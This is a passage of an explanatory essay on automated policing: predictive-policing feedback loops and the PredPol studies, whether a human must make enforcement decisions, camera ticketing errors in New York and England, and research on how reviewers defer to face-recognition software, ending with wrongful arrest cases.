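The images that investigators submit for searching have their own retention rules. According to Biometric Update, the Information Commissioner's Office could not establish that Metropolitan Police investigators were following these rules. It also warned that because staff delete the images by hand, a missed review could leave an image on the system.

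### How a forecast can feed itself

Crime forecasts add a further problem because they influence where police collect their next records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an urn that holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send their only patrol to the district of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officers find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The district they did not visit gains no ball, however much crime it had that day.

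Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with six recorded crimes and B with four. A patrol finds a crime on half its visits to either area. Over the next 100 days, about 60 patrols go to A and find 30 crimes, while about 40 go to B and find 20. A still has 60 per cent of the recorded crimes, but its lead has grown from two crimes to 12 and now looks much better supported.

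| Where patrols go | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| After 100 days, in proportion to records | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| After 100 days, always to the higher total | 56 | 4 | 93% |
| After 100 days, equally to both | 31 | 29 | 52% |

The table gives averages, but a few lucky finds early on can change the outcome a great deal. Ensign and colleagues show that, when police allocate patrols in proportion to the records, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the two starting counts. If those counts are six and four, A ends up with more than 80 per cent about one time in 12, and B ends up ahead about one time in four. A longer history makes the mistake more stable. If the counts are 600 and 400, A's share stays within about three percentage points of 60 per cent about 19 times in 20.

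If the districts do differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. When a patrol finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, but this takes a very long time. If both districts started with the same number of records, A's records would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before B had 90 per cent of the total. The process is much quicker if police always choose the top-ranked district or if old records drop out. In simulations that used Oakland's data and gradually discarded old records, the model came to send every patrol to the busiest district within 1,000 days. When the other district was the second busiest, estimated drug use would have justified sending 57 per cent of patrols to the busiest.

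Reports from the public weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the patrol is. If they have half the weight in the example of 10 and 11 per cent, district B ends up with 53.6 per cent of patrols instead of all of them, which is close to its true share of crime, 52.4 per cent. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, then the best-known commercial forecasting system, and found that it still seemed vulnerable to the loop when the data included many public reports.

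Their remedy is to discount crimes that officers discover in heavily patrolled places. If police patrol A on nine days out of ten and B on the tenth, they should keep only a tenth of the crimes that patrols discover in A and nine-tenths of those in B. This requires knowing whether an officer discovered each crime or a member of the public reported it, which Plainfield's crime reports did not show.

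### Forecasts in Oakland and Plainfield

PredPol's method came from the study of earthquakes. It gives each small area a background rate of crime and raises it after every recorded incident, as if a burglary had aftershocks:

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the background rate for area $r$, $t_i$ is the time of an earlier incident there, $\theta$ sets how large the aftershocks are, and $\omega$ sets how fast they fade. The formula does not include race, and the company offered this as evidence that its product respected civil rights.

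Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011 to see which areas it would have marked for extra patrols. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. In a second run, they assumed that extra patrols would find 20 per cent more crime wherever they went, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted, with steadily increasing confidence, that most of the crime was in the places it had already chosen.

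This was a simulation that no Oakland patrol followed, and the 20 per cent was an assumption. Lum and Isaac showed what the algorithm would do with biased drug records, but PredPol's developers objected that forecasting systems mostly use records of other crimes.

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed forecasting tools while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, they found evidence that records from the period of misconduct could have reached the tools. Chicago police, for example, had both a documented record of unlawful practices and a "heat list" of people they thought likely to be involved in violence. The researchers relied on public documents and had no access to the software, so they could not measure how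 much bad records had changed any forecast.

The Markup tested whether PredPol's predictions for Plainfield came true. It found the predictions on an unprotected server and obtained the city's crime reports and patrol records. It excluded predictions for places that officers had visited, which left 23,631 from February to December 2018. A prediction counted as correct if someone later reported the predicted type of crime in the predicted place during the predicted shift, which lasted over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 were correct, or less than half of 1 per cent.

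That figure is a poor measure of the software because there were only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types to predict. At 80 predictions a day, even an excellent system would have been wrong nearly every time. The share of crimes the software anticipated is more useful. It anticipated 34 of the 336, or 10 per cent, including 20 of the 139 robberies and serious assaults, or 14 per cent. The Markup described the software as only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. On a rough calculation, though, the boxes for robbery and serious assault covered about 2 per cent of the city at any time, so the software did about seven times better than chance on those crimes. For burglary it did only about twice as well as chance.

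An officer who knows the town could also predict crime much better than chance, because crime clusters in familiar places. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in 2019 that her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. Plainfield's police said they had never used the software to direct patrols, despite paying $20,500 for the first year.

Most of these tools are no longer in use. Chicago abandoned its heat list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter, but said it had not bought the code that predicted crime.

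Police forecasting has continued. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 British forces had used systems that forecast where crime would happen, and 11 had used systems that assess individuals. In August 2025 the British government announced an AI crime map for England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030. Evidence about PredPol doesn't show how well these newer systems work, but they will have the same gaps if they rely on the same kinds of records.

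### How far the developers' reply holds

PredPol's founders answered their critics with a field trial. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argue that most forecasting by place uses burglaries, robberies and other crimes that the public report, so any feedback loop would send police towards people who had asked for help. They tested for bias with data from three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. The map was randomly chosen to come from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which.

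The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, and total arrests did not rise. Arrests within the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes, which the paper attributes to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same with and without the algorithm in two divisions, and lower with it in the third, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9.

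The trial is better evidence about real patrols than the Oakland simulation, but it addresses a narrower question. It compared software with an analyst who was also trying to find crime hot spots, so it could not detect a bias that both shared. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure stops and searches, and that arrests in Los Angeles might already have been biased. The trial was also not a good test of the feedback loop, because the two methods alternated in the same divisions and crimes that officers recorded on the algorithm's days could influence the analyst's next map.

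The reply is strongest for crimes that victims nearly always report. The Pittsburgh field experiment in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) chose its patrol areas from serious violent crimes, partly because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are nearby. The paper warns that feedback loops remain possible with drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues also say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, discretionary offences or personal information. Their defence therefore does not cover a list of individuals like Chicago's. It also does not address the Bogotá result, where forecasts based only on victims' reports went wrong.

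Giving the job back to an analyst would not solve the problem either. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with two versions of traditional hot-spot mapping, in which police go where recent crimes are densest. All three concentrated patrols over time. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five, although its bias grew faster on some measures. In some scenarios the bias was towards white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. The simulation treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, so it could not measure which unreported crimes each method would have missed.

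## Does imperfect information mean that a human must decide?

Human judgement will be "the lynchpin of public safety for the foreseeable future", according to an opinion piece in Security Magazine, because software cannot wholly replace it. Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, points out that officers also work with partial information and very little time, but still wants a vigilant human in every AI loop. Written out in full, the argument from poor information is:

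1. The sensor readings and records behind automated police intelligence are unreliable.
2. Mistakes that lead to coercive action do grave harm.
3. A person can supply what the software lacks.
4. None of this will change soon.
5. So a person must make the decision.

The inputs vary in reliability. False alerts from live facial recognition in London are now rare, but nobody knows what share of gunshot alerts are correct, and crime records omit unreported crimes. Poor inputs alone are not a reason to prefer a human to a machine, because an officer who has only a bad alert to go on is no better placed than the software. If the alerts are bad enough, the obvious remedy is to stop using the tool.

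How grave a mistake is depends on what the police do next, and failing to act can also do grave harm. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is correct, $L_F$ the harm of acting on a false alert and $L_M$ the harm of ignoring a true one. Acting does less harm on average when

$$p > \frac{L_F}{L_F + L_M}$$

The same poor data could justify sending a patrol car automatically but rule out an automatic arrest, because how sure the police need to be depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose that failing to reach a shooting is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip. Police should then go whenever the chance of a real shooting is above about 2 per cent, and New York's gunshot alerts meet that threshold even if every unconfirmed one was a false alarm. If arresting the wrong man is ten times as bad as failing to arrest the right one today, police need to be at least 91 per cent sure before making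 an arrest. These weights are invented, and the first leaves out the harm a patrol can do when it arrives expecting a gunman.

### What a second look can add

Whether a person can supply what the software lacks depends on what that person has access to. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, has a result called the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the scene, $Y$ the recording of it, and $Z$ anything that someone produces from the recording alone, such as a similarity score, a sharpened picture or a written description. Since $Z$ depends on the scene only through the recording, the three form a chain, and

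$$X \to Y \to Z \quad\text{implies}\quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much, on average, the recording reduces uncertainty about the scene. Processing can lose some of that information but can't add to it. If two brothers would have produced the same blurred image, no calculation on the image will show which of them walked past. Software that sharpens a blurred face takes the extra detail from faces in its training data, so the result may look realistic but show a different person.

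The same limit applies to an officer who looks only at the recording. Twenty years of experience may help the officer interpret the recording, but they don't provide another observation of the scene.

A second look by a person can still be useful, because software rarely extracts everything a recording contains. A comparison of faces would have left out the build and walk that reportedly set Colin McMahon apart from the man in the IKEA footage. Anyone who watched the footage with McMahon in the room could have noticed these differences. People's advantage will shrink as software extracts more from each recording, but the recording will still limit what either can learn from it.

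Getting past that limit takes another source, $W$:

$$I(X;Y,W) = I(X;Y) + I(X;W \mid Y)$$

The last term is the information that the new source adds beyond the recording. It is zero if $W$ is a colleague's opinion of the same still image. It can be large if $W$ is a passport, a visit to an address, a call to the agency that reported a car stolen, or a time card showing that the suspect was at work.

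Suppose a camera shows a student with an object that is equally likely to be a gun or a phone, and software that makes the best possible reading of the image is right 80 per cent of the time. A person who reads the same image equally well will give the same answer, so both will be wrong one time in five. A teacher standing near the student may also be right 80 per cent of the time, but her mistakes are independent of the software's. She and the software will agree in 68 per cent of cases, and when they do they will be right 94 per cent of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Her report doesn't raise the overall share of correct answers above 80 per cent, but the police can use it to separate the cases they can act on from those that need another enquiry.

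A person therefore helps most by finding new information. This supports requiring police to have an independent source before taking coercive action, but it doesn't yet show that a human must find that source or make the decision.

### The case for letting software decide

People also make many mistakes. New York police still write all their civil tickets for offences such as drinking in public by hand. Feuerherd (2026), in *As NYPD cracked down on quality-of-life violations*, reports that hearing officers threw out about 46,000 of the 98,000 tickets issued in the last fiscal year, or 47 per cent. Most of the dismissed tickets had defects in the notice or in how officers served it, so the dismissals don't show that the people ticketed were innocent. But software would have avoided handwriting errors such as an illegible legal code.

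Officers can also get the law wrong for years. In 2019, New York City began allowing cyclists to ride through a red light when pedestrians have a "walk" signal, but police kept ticketing them under a state law that did not account for this. A state judge has now found every such ticket since 2019 invalid, according to the April edition of Streetsblog's *Tuesday's Headlines* (2026). Correcting a program would have been easier than retraining thousands of officers, though a mistake in the program would have affected every cyclist it ticketed.

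Requiring human approval can also cause delay. Security Magazine gives a hypothetical example in which dozens of people ring the emergency services about one crash, but only one caller mentions that the lorry is a tanker. Software that compares the calls could warn firefighters before any of the call-takers had put the facts together. If a person had to approve the warning, the firefighters might get it too late. The software in this example also combines independent reports, which is what a human check is supposed to do.

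Technology also improves faster than many people expect. Anyone who ruled out automation for the foreseeable future because of London's false facial recognition alerts in 2020 would have been out of date within five years. The British government wants a crime-mapping system in use by 2030, and according to Karanasios it will draw on data from councils and social services as well as police forces.

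The most serious challenge to the argument would be a system that checks its own alerts against other evidence. Suppose a number-plate reader flags a hired car as stolen. Before alerting anyone, the software could compare the car's make and colour with the registration, check which state issued the plate, and query the agency that reported the theft. These checks would take seconds and would probably have prevented the gunpoint stops of Denise Green, Brittney Gilliam and Brian Hofer. They would also run every time, even at the end of an officer's long shift. For mistakes of this kind, an automatic check looks better than relying on an officer to remember to check.

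Comparing sources would work less well where they only appear to be independent. A wrong entry in a police database may pass to the council and then to social services. All three databases would then contain the same error, and a system that counted matching records would give it a higher confidence score without any new evidence. A human investigator can make the same mistake, but can also ring the council and ask where it got the information. Software could trace the source only if every record carried a reliable note of its origin.

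Automated corroboration would also intrude on privacy. A system could have found Jalil Richardson's time cards by itself only if it had access to employers' records, and to be useful in other cases it would need access to everyone's. A detective can instead ask one employer about one man. Some evidence, such as a neighbour's memory or the suspect's own explanation, is not in any database until somebody asks for it. Software could ask questions by telephone, but there is little public evidence on how well such a police system would work or whether people would answer it candidly.

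### Reasons that do not depend on errors

Even if sensors were perfect and every database complete, there would still be reasons to involve people. These reasons are easy to confuse with the argument that a human must decide because information is imperfect.

Someone has to be answerable for a decision, which means explaining it, putting it right and facing the consequences if it was unjustified. Software can't be dismissed or give evidence under oath about its reasons. But a chief constable can answer for a system without having seen each alert, much as an employer answers for what staff do. A junior officer who has to approve hundreds of matches a day may be blamed for a mistake they had no fair chance to catch. Answerability is therefore a reason to have a named person with the power to stop the system, but that person may supervise it rather than approve each decision.

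The person affected should also have a hearing. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises debates about human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses a system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. The paper covers life-changing decisions in general, but this point applies well to policing. Better sensors would reduce the need for hearings to correct the facts, but a driver may accept that she stopped in a bus lane and explain that her passenger had collapsed. Even if her explanation changes nothing, many people would say that the state owes her the chance to give it. The listener must be able to change the outcome, but need not be the person who checked the alert.

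Discretion involves values as well as facts. Streetsblog's *Cyclists in Criminal Court Say Mamdani's Bike Crackdown* (2026) describes a morning when a New York judge, John Walsh, handled about three dozen summonses, mostly for allegedly riding through red lights. He dismissed most of them, some because of errors or missing details and others as a warning. A perfect camera could prove that a cyclist rode through a red light, but not that the cyclist deserved a penalty.

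A good objection to this is that discretion also lets in bias. Streetsblog's reporter noted that the cyclists in court that day were overwhelmingly young men of colour who needed an interpreter. A camera that tickets every car in a bus lane does not pick drivers by their appearance, although officials still choose which streets get cameras. Officials can also exercise some discretion in advance by writing a warning period or a margin above the speed limit into the rules, but they can't anticipate every emergency, such as a passenger collapsing.

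### Speed cameras and bus lanes

Automated traffic enforcement is a useful test of these arguments because it comes closer than almost any other police work to letting a machine impose a penalty. Most people tolerate it, largely because of its limits. The sensor is calibrated, so measurement errors are small. The offence is narrow enough to need little interpretation. The penalty is modest, so a refund can undo most of the harm, and drivers can contest it with information the camera did not have. An arrest based on a face match has almost none of these advantages.

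New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) puts cameras on its buses to catch drivers who get in the way. The City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* lists only three offences: standing or parking in a bus lane, stopping at a bus stop and double parking. The programme covered 62 routes by May 2026, according to MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, May 15* (2026), and it seems to work. Streetsblog's *Go ACE! Bus Stops Are Clearer Than Ever* (2026) reports that, by the MTA's own figures, the number of drivers caught blocking bus stops fell by 40 per cent and buses ran 5 per cent faster on average.

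But the cameras led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets on two routes, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 went to vehicles in legal parking spaces, because the software had a faulty map of the kerb. Most of the others went to drivers during a 60-day warning period, when nobody should have been fined. The city says that a person reviews every violation its traffic cameras record, which is more than 40,000 a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 42 people working eight hours without a break. The city's transport department would not say how many reviewers it has, or how they missed the mistakes.

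The two kinds of mistake needed different checks. Johnatan Cuji said the photograph on his ticket clearly showed his car outside the bus lane. If so, a reviewer who knew the kerb markings could have cancelled the ticket after looking at the photograph properly. A photograph from the warning period might show a car that was in the bus lane, and a reviewer could not have found the mistake without knowing the date on which fines began.

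The right to contest did not work well either. George Han received about a dozen tickets for parking legally, and his attempts to fight them were going badly until a local television station covered the story, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). He received letters of apology only after that coverage. Fines rise from $50 to $250 for repeat violations, so five tickets from the same software error within a year would cost a driver $750. The authority says it has cancelled all the mistaken tickets and is refunding anyone who paid.

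A less visible fault affected some of England's motorways, where electronic signs change the speed limit with the traffic and cameras enforce the limit shown. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* describes a delay of about ten seconds between sign and camera, so a driver could pass a sign showing 60 mph while the camera was still enforcing 40. National Highways, the public company that runs these roads, counted about 2,650 wrongful activations since 2021 out of roughly six million, or about one in 2,300.

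Avon and Somerset Police's *Speed camera certificates* includes calibration certificates for this camera model, the HADECS3X. Calibration can show that a camera measures speed correctly, but not that it is using the limit on the sign. An officer who checked the camera's evidence would have seen a car doing 55 and a recorded limit of 40, with nothing to indicate a mistake. A driver's dashcam exposed the fault because it had recorded the sign. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026) quotes Tracy Westall, who led the independent review, as writing that the problem could have stayed undetected without the footage.

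Even then, the correction was slow. Police alerted National Highways in January 2025, but the company did not tell the Department for Transport until September, according to Highways Magazine. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* reports that the review found ten missed opportunities to respond sooner. Speeding penalties are also not always minor. In a House of Lords debate reported by Westminster Brief, a peer asked whether drivers had had their penalty points removed as well as their money returned. Points can lead to someone losing their driving licence and a job that depends on it, which a refund will not restore.

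In November 2026 the Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, which makes their data easier to use as evidence in court, after tests revealed a possible further fault. National Highways put the probability of the conditions for this fault at no more than 0.1 per cent and had no evidence that it had affected any driver. Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026) quotes the roads minister, Justin Madders, as refusing to accept even a "hypothetical risk" of incorrect prosecutions. Ministers did not consider a very low error rate good enough when the cameras' output could serve directly as proof of an offence.

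Cameras also leave work for officers. Bus speeds fell on nine New York routes that had camera enforcement, and the July edition of Streetsblog's *Tuesday's Headlines* (2026) attributes the fall on eight of them to drivers who hide their number plates. Better software can't read a plate that is hidden from the camera, but an officer can walk round the car to check it.

### What "foreseeable future" can cover

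Police already leave some decisions to software. When London's facial recognition cameras give no alert, the person walks on and nobody reviews that decision. Software could also send a patrol to a suspected shooting where delay is dangerous, provided the officers know how uncertain the alert is and don't treat it as grounds to search whoever they find. Fines for narrowly defined traffic offences can be nearly automatic if drivers can contest them quickly and effectively.

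The claim is much stronger for searches, arrests, detention and force against a particular person. These decisions often depend on facts that no sensor recorded, such as why someone was there or whether another person can vouch for them. Mistakes can also cause harm that no refund can undo, such as 86 days in jail. For now, officers are also best able to make the visit or phone call that would reveal a mistake. A human should make these decisions as long as that remains true, but the requirement gives little protection if the officer has no time to check.

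A better match score would not be enough to refute the claim, since even a correct match can't prove that someone committed a crime. Software would have to find independent evidence at least as reliably as officers do, in field trials where the true answers were known. It would also have to cause fewer wrongful arrests without missing more offenders, and without standing access to everybody's private records. If a system did this for one kind of decision, poor information would no longer be a reason to keep a human in that decision. Any remaining case for human involvement would rest on answerability, hearings and discretion. Those might call for a person who can hear a challenge and cancel the action more than for one who approves each alert.

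## How well people check what the machine tells them

An officer checking a face match is usually comparing photographs of a stranger. People are very good at recognising faces they know, even in poor pictures, but much worse with unfamiliar ones. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, note that people can misjudge up to a fifth of unfamiliar pairs even when the photographs are clear, evenly lit and taken from the same angle.

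### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

A retrospective search makes the task harder, because the software returns a list of the most similar faces it can find. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport staff on such lists. In each trial, staff saw a passport applicant's photograph above eight faces that the software had picked from more than a million passports. In half the trials, one of the eight was an older photograph of the applicant. Staff had 18 seconds to find it or decide that it wasn't there.

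The 24 officers who reviewed such lists in their daily work gave the right answer 48.1 per cent of the time, and a comparison group of 48 students and members of the public did so 47.6 per cent of the time. "Not there" was the right answer in half the trials, so someone who always gave that answer without looking would have scored 50 per cent, while missing every fraudulent applicant and accusing no innocent ones.

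The officers had been in the job for eight years on average, and the longest-serving did no better than the newest. A likely reason is that they rarely find out when they are wrong.

Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, scored 69.1 per cent. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else but picked the wrong one less often, which matters more if a wrong pick can lead to an arrest. *Super-recognisers*, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, do about as well. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven of them averaged 76 per cent on the same kind of test, but the groups are so small that their lead over the examiners could easily be chance.

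Police may do better or worse than these figures. Two-thirds of the passport applicants were children, teenagers or young adults, whose faces had often changed a lot between photographs, and a detective can take longer than 18 seconds. But a detective often starts from a CCTV still, which is much poorer in quality than a passport photograph. White and colleagues also point out that a larger database makes the reviewer's task harder, because it contains more strangers who closely resemble the person pictured. The database that produced Alvi Choudhury's face held about 19 million images.

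### Knowing the answer in advance

The person checking a match usually knows what the software has concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such knowledge affects people's judgement. They showed 12 pairs of faces to 376 volunteers in Maryland, who rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The rest also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from either a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels were right half the time.

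| Label | Said "same" when it was the same person | Said "same" when it was two people | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If $H$ is the share of true pairs that someone accepts, $F$ is the share of false pairs, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve,

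$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Volunteers' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell faces apart, hardly changed, and the differences were within the margin of error. But their criterion shifted, and those who saw "same person" accepted a weaker resemblance as a match.

Settling for less is sensible if the label is usually right. But it makes the reviewer most likely to make a mistake where the software has already made one, so the reviewer's answer stops being a second opinion. In the earlier example of the teacher and the camera, the teacher's report was useful because her mistakes were independent of the software's. A reviewer who has seen the label loses some of that independence.

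Volunteers gave as much weight to labels from a human as to labels from a computer, even though 18 per cent of those asked about other people's ability to identify a face said they distrusted it, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about computers. This matters in Britain, where a trained operator checks a retrospective match before passing it to an investigator. The investigator then has two judgements in favour of the match, but the computer's may have strongly influenced the operator's.

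Telling people to disregard the software may not help much. Fysh and Bindemann used labels that were right for 60 per cent of face pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest. People did worse on the wrongly labelled pairs, although the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels had more influence when masks covered part of the face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, published in 2025, found that labels also had more influence when people were in a hurry. Officers at a live deployment often have to judge a partly hidden face in a few seconds.

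Other details on the screen can affect how alike two faces seem. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a picture of an offender with three candidates that facial recognition had supposedly found. In one task each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score, and in the other each had randomly assigned biographical information, which was incriminating for one of them. Participants thought that the candidate with the high score, or with the incriminating background, looked most like the offender. They also misidentified the candidate with the incriminating background most often. A custody photograph comes from an earlier arrest, so a detective who knows the source of the picture has a similar hint of guilt before comparing the faces.

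### When the software is nearly always right

A common assumption is that people and software will correct each other's mistakes and so do better together than either would alone. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested this in five online experiments. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces unaided and then another 84 with the software's answer on the screen. In the first experiment, they knew the software would be right 97.6 per cent of the time, or on 82 of the 84 pairs.

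The 53 people in the aided group got about 63 pairs right alone and about 70 with the software's help. They would have got 82 if they had copied all its answers. They rejected many of its correct answers and accepted some of its mistakes. When the software wrongly said that two different people were the same, their accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with about three for people who had no help.

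Carragher and Hancock ran another experiment to test whether people had missed the software's mistakes because they were too hard to notice. This time the software failed on eight pairs that nearly everybody gets right unaided. The human-machine team still did worse than the software alone, at 82.9 per cent against 90.5, and people's accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the software got them wrong. Carragher and Hancock had expected the team to do better, since people only had to correct the obvious mistakes and copy the software's other answers.

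A version of the software that was right only 55 per cent of the time did not lower the participants' accuracy, though, even when they had not been told how bad it was. They seem to have noticed that it was unreliable overall, but they were much worse at noticing individual mistakes by a generally reliable system, which is what a police reviewer has to do.

These participants were members of the public, working online with little at stake. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a 2024 follow-up, found that people who were already good at matching faces tended to do best with the software's help, so forces could improve their checks by testing staff on this skill before giving them the job. It also found that people trusted the software more after using it. If the same happens to officers, they may become less watchful with experience.

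Rare mistakes are also harder to catch. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people checking photo identification missed more impostors when only one in ten people was an impostor. Software can help, according to the 2024 study *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, though it can also bias the person using it. London's live cameras produced ten false alerts among 2,077, or about one in 208. An officer could work for weeks without seeing a false alert, and one who approved every alert would be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

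As alerts become more accurate, a reviewer who makes errors at the same rate rejects more correct alerts for each false one caught. With London's 2,077 alerts, a reviewer who rejected 60 per cent of false alerts and 15 per cent of correct ones would catch six false alerts and reject about 310 correct ones. If half the alerts were false, the reviewer would catch about 620 and wrongly reject about 155. Losing 310 correct alerts to catch six false ones could still be worthwhile if a wrongful stop is bad enough, but better software has made the check much less attractive. A reviewer who can ask the passer-by for a name can avoid this problem, because the answer can correct both kinds of mistake.

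### Advice that people ignore

People do not always give in to a machine. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations contradicted the officers' professional intuition while others agreed with it, and only some came with an explanation. According to ALGOPOL, the Dutch research group behind the study, the officers trusted the system only when it confirmed what they already thought. Explaining the recommendations made no difference.

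This is reassuring if the software is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means the software doesn't make the officer any more accurate. If the two are as reliable as the teacher and the camera, an officer who follows the software only when it agrees with their own judgement is still right 80 per cent of the time. The software only makes the officer more confident when they agree, including in the 4 per cent of all cases where both are wrong.

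The best evidence from real decisions comes from criminal courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a score that estimates whether someone will commit another offence or miss a court date if released before trial. The court calculated the score for nearly 1,900 arrests, but the judge saw it only if the case number was even. The researchers found that showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Man and Machine* and similarly concluded that such scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and judges often override them.

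Whether they are right to do so depends on why they do it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the software's prediction and the judge's as

$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X), \qquad \hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

Here $X$ is the recorded information, such as age and previous convictions, $U$ is relevant information that only the judge has, such as signs of remorse, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. Overrides based on $U$ improve the prediction, while those based on $\varepsilon$ make it worse. There is little evidence on which is more common. The scores are also fairly weak, so a judge who ignores one may lose little useful information. If one released defendant goes on to offend or miss court and another does not, the tools used before trial give the first a higher score between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

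A judge has time, a file and the defendant in the room, so a study of live police work is more useful here. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials of live facial recognition for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Fussey and Murray could assess 42 alerts. Officers judged 16 of them not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but four disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had correctly identified eight.

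New Statesman gives the result as an error rate of 81 per cent, because only eight of the 42 alerts were confirmed as correct, but that is the software's error rate before officers checked the alerts. Their checks raised the share of correct matches from 19 per cent of alerts to 36 per cent of stops. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers caught about half of the false ones. They also stopped 14 innocent people because of a resemblance. The cameras now give far fewer false alerts, but nobody has published a similar independent count of which alerts London's officers accept and reject today.

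### Four people the check failed

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was sitting outside his high school in Baltimore County after football practice when gun-detection software mistook his crisp packet for a weapon. Lungu and Johnson, two researchers at the University of Virginia, describe how police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff had already reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal, apparently unaware of this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. The security staff had no way to make sure the responding police knew about the cancellation, but either the principal or the school's officer could have stopped the response by asking them what they had seen.

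Facial recognition linked Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and the first person to review the match missed the error. WDAY, a broadcaster in Fargo, reported that a detective there compared the bank's footage with her driving licence and social media pictures, and wrote that her features, build and hair matched. Police arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four grandchildren, and she spent more than five months in jail. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing that she was spending money in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

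The detective could have asked for those records or telephoned Lipps before seeking a warrant. Once there was a warrant, the process gave others little reason to look at the match again. When one American state asks another to hand over a suspect, the second state's courts mainly check that the paperwork is in order and that they have the person it names, which in this case they did. Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve.

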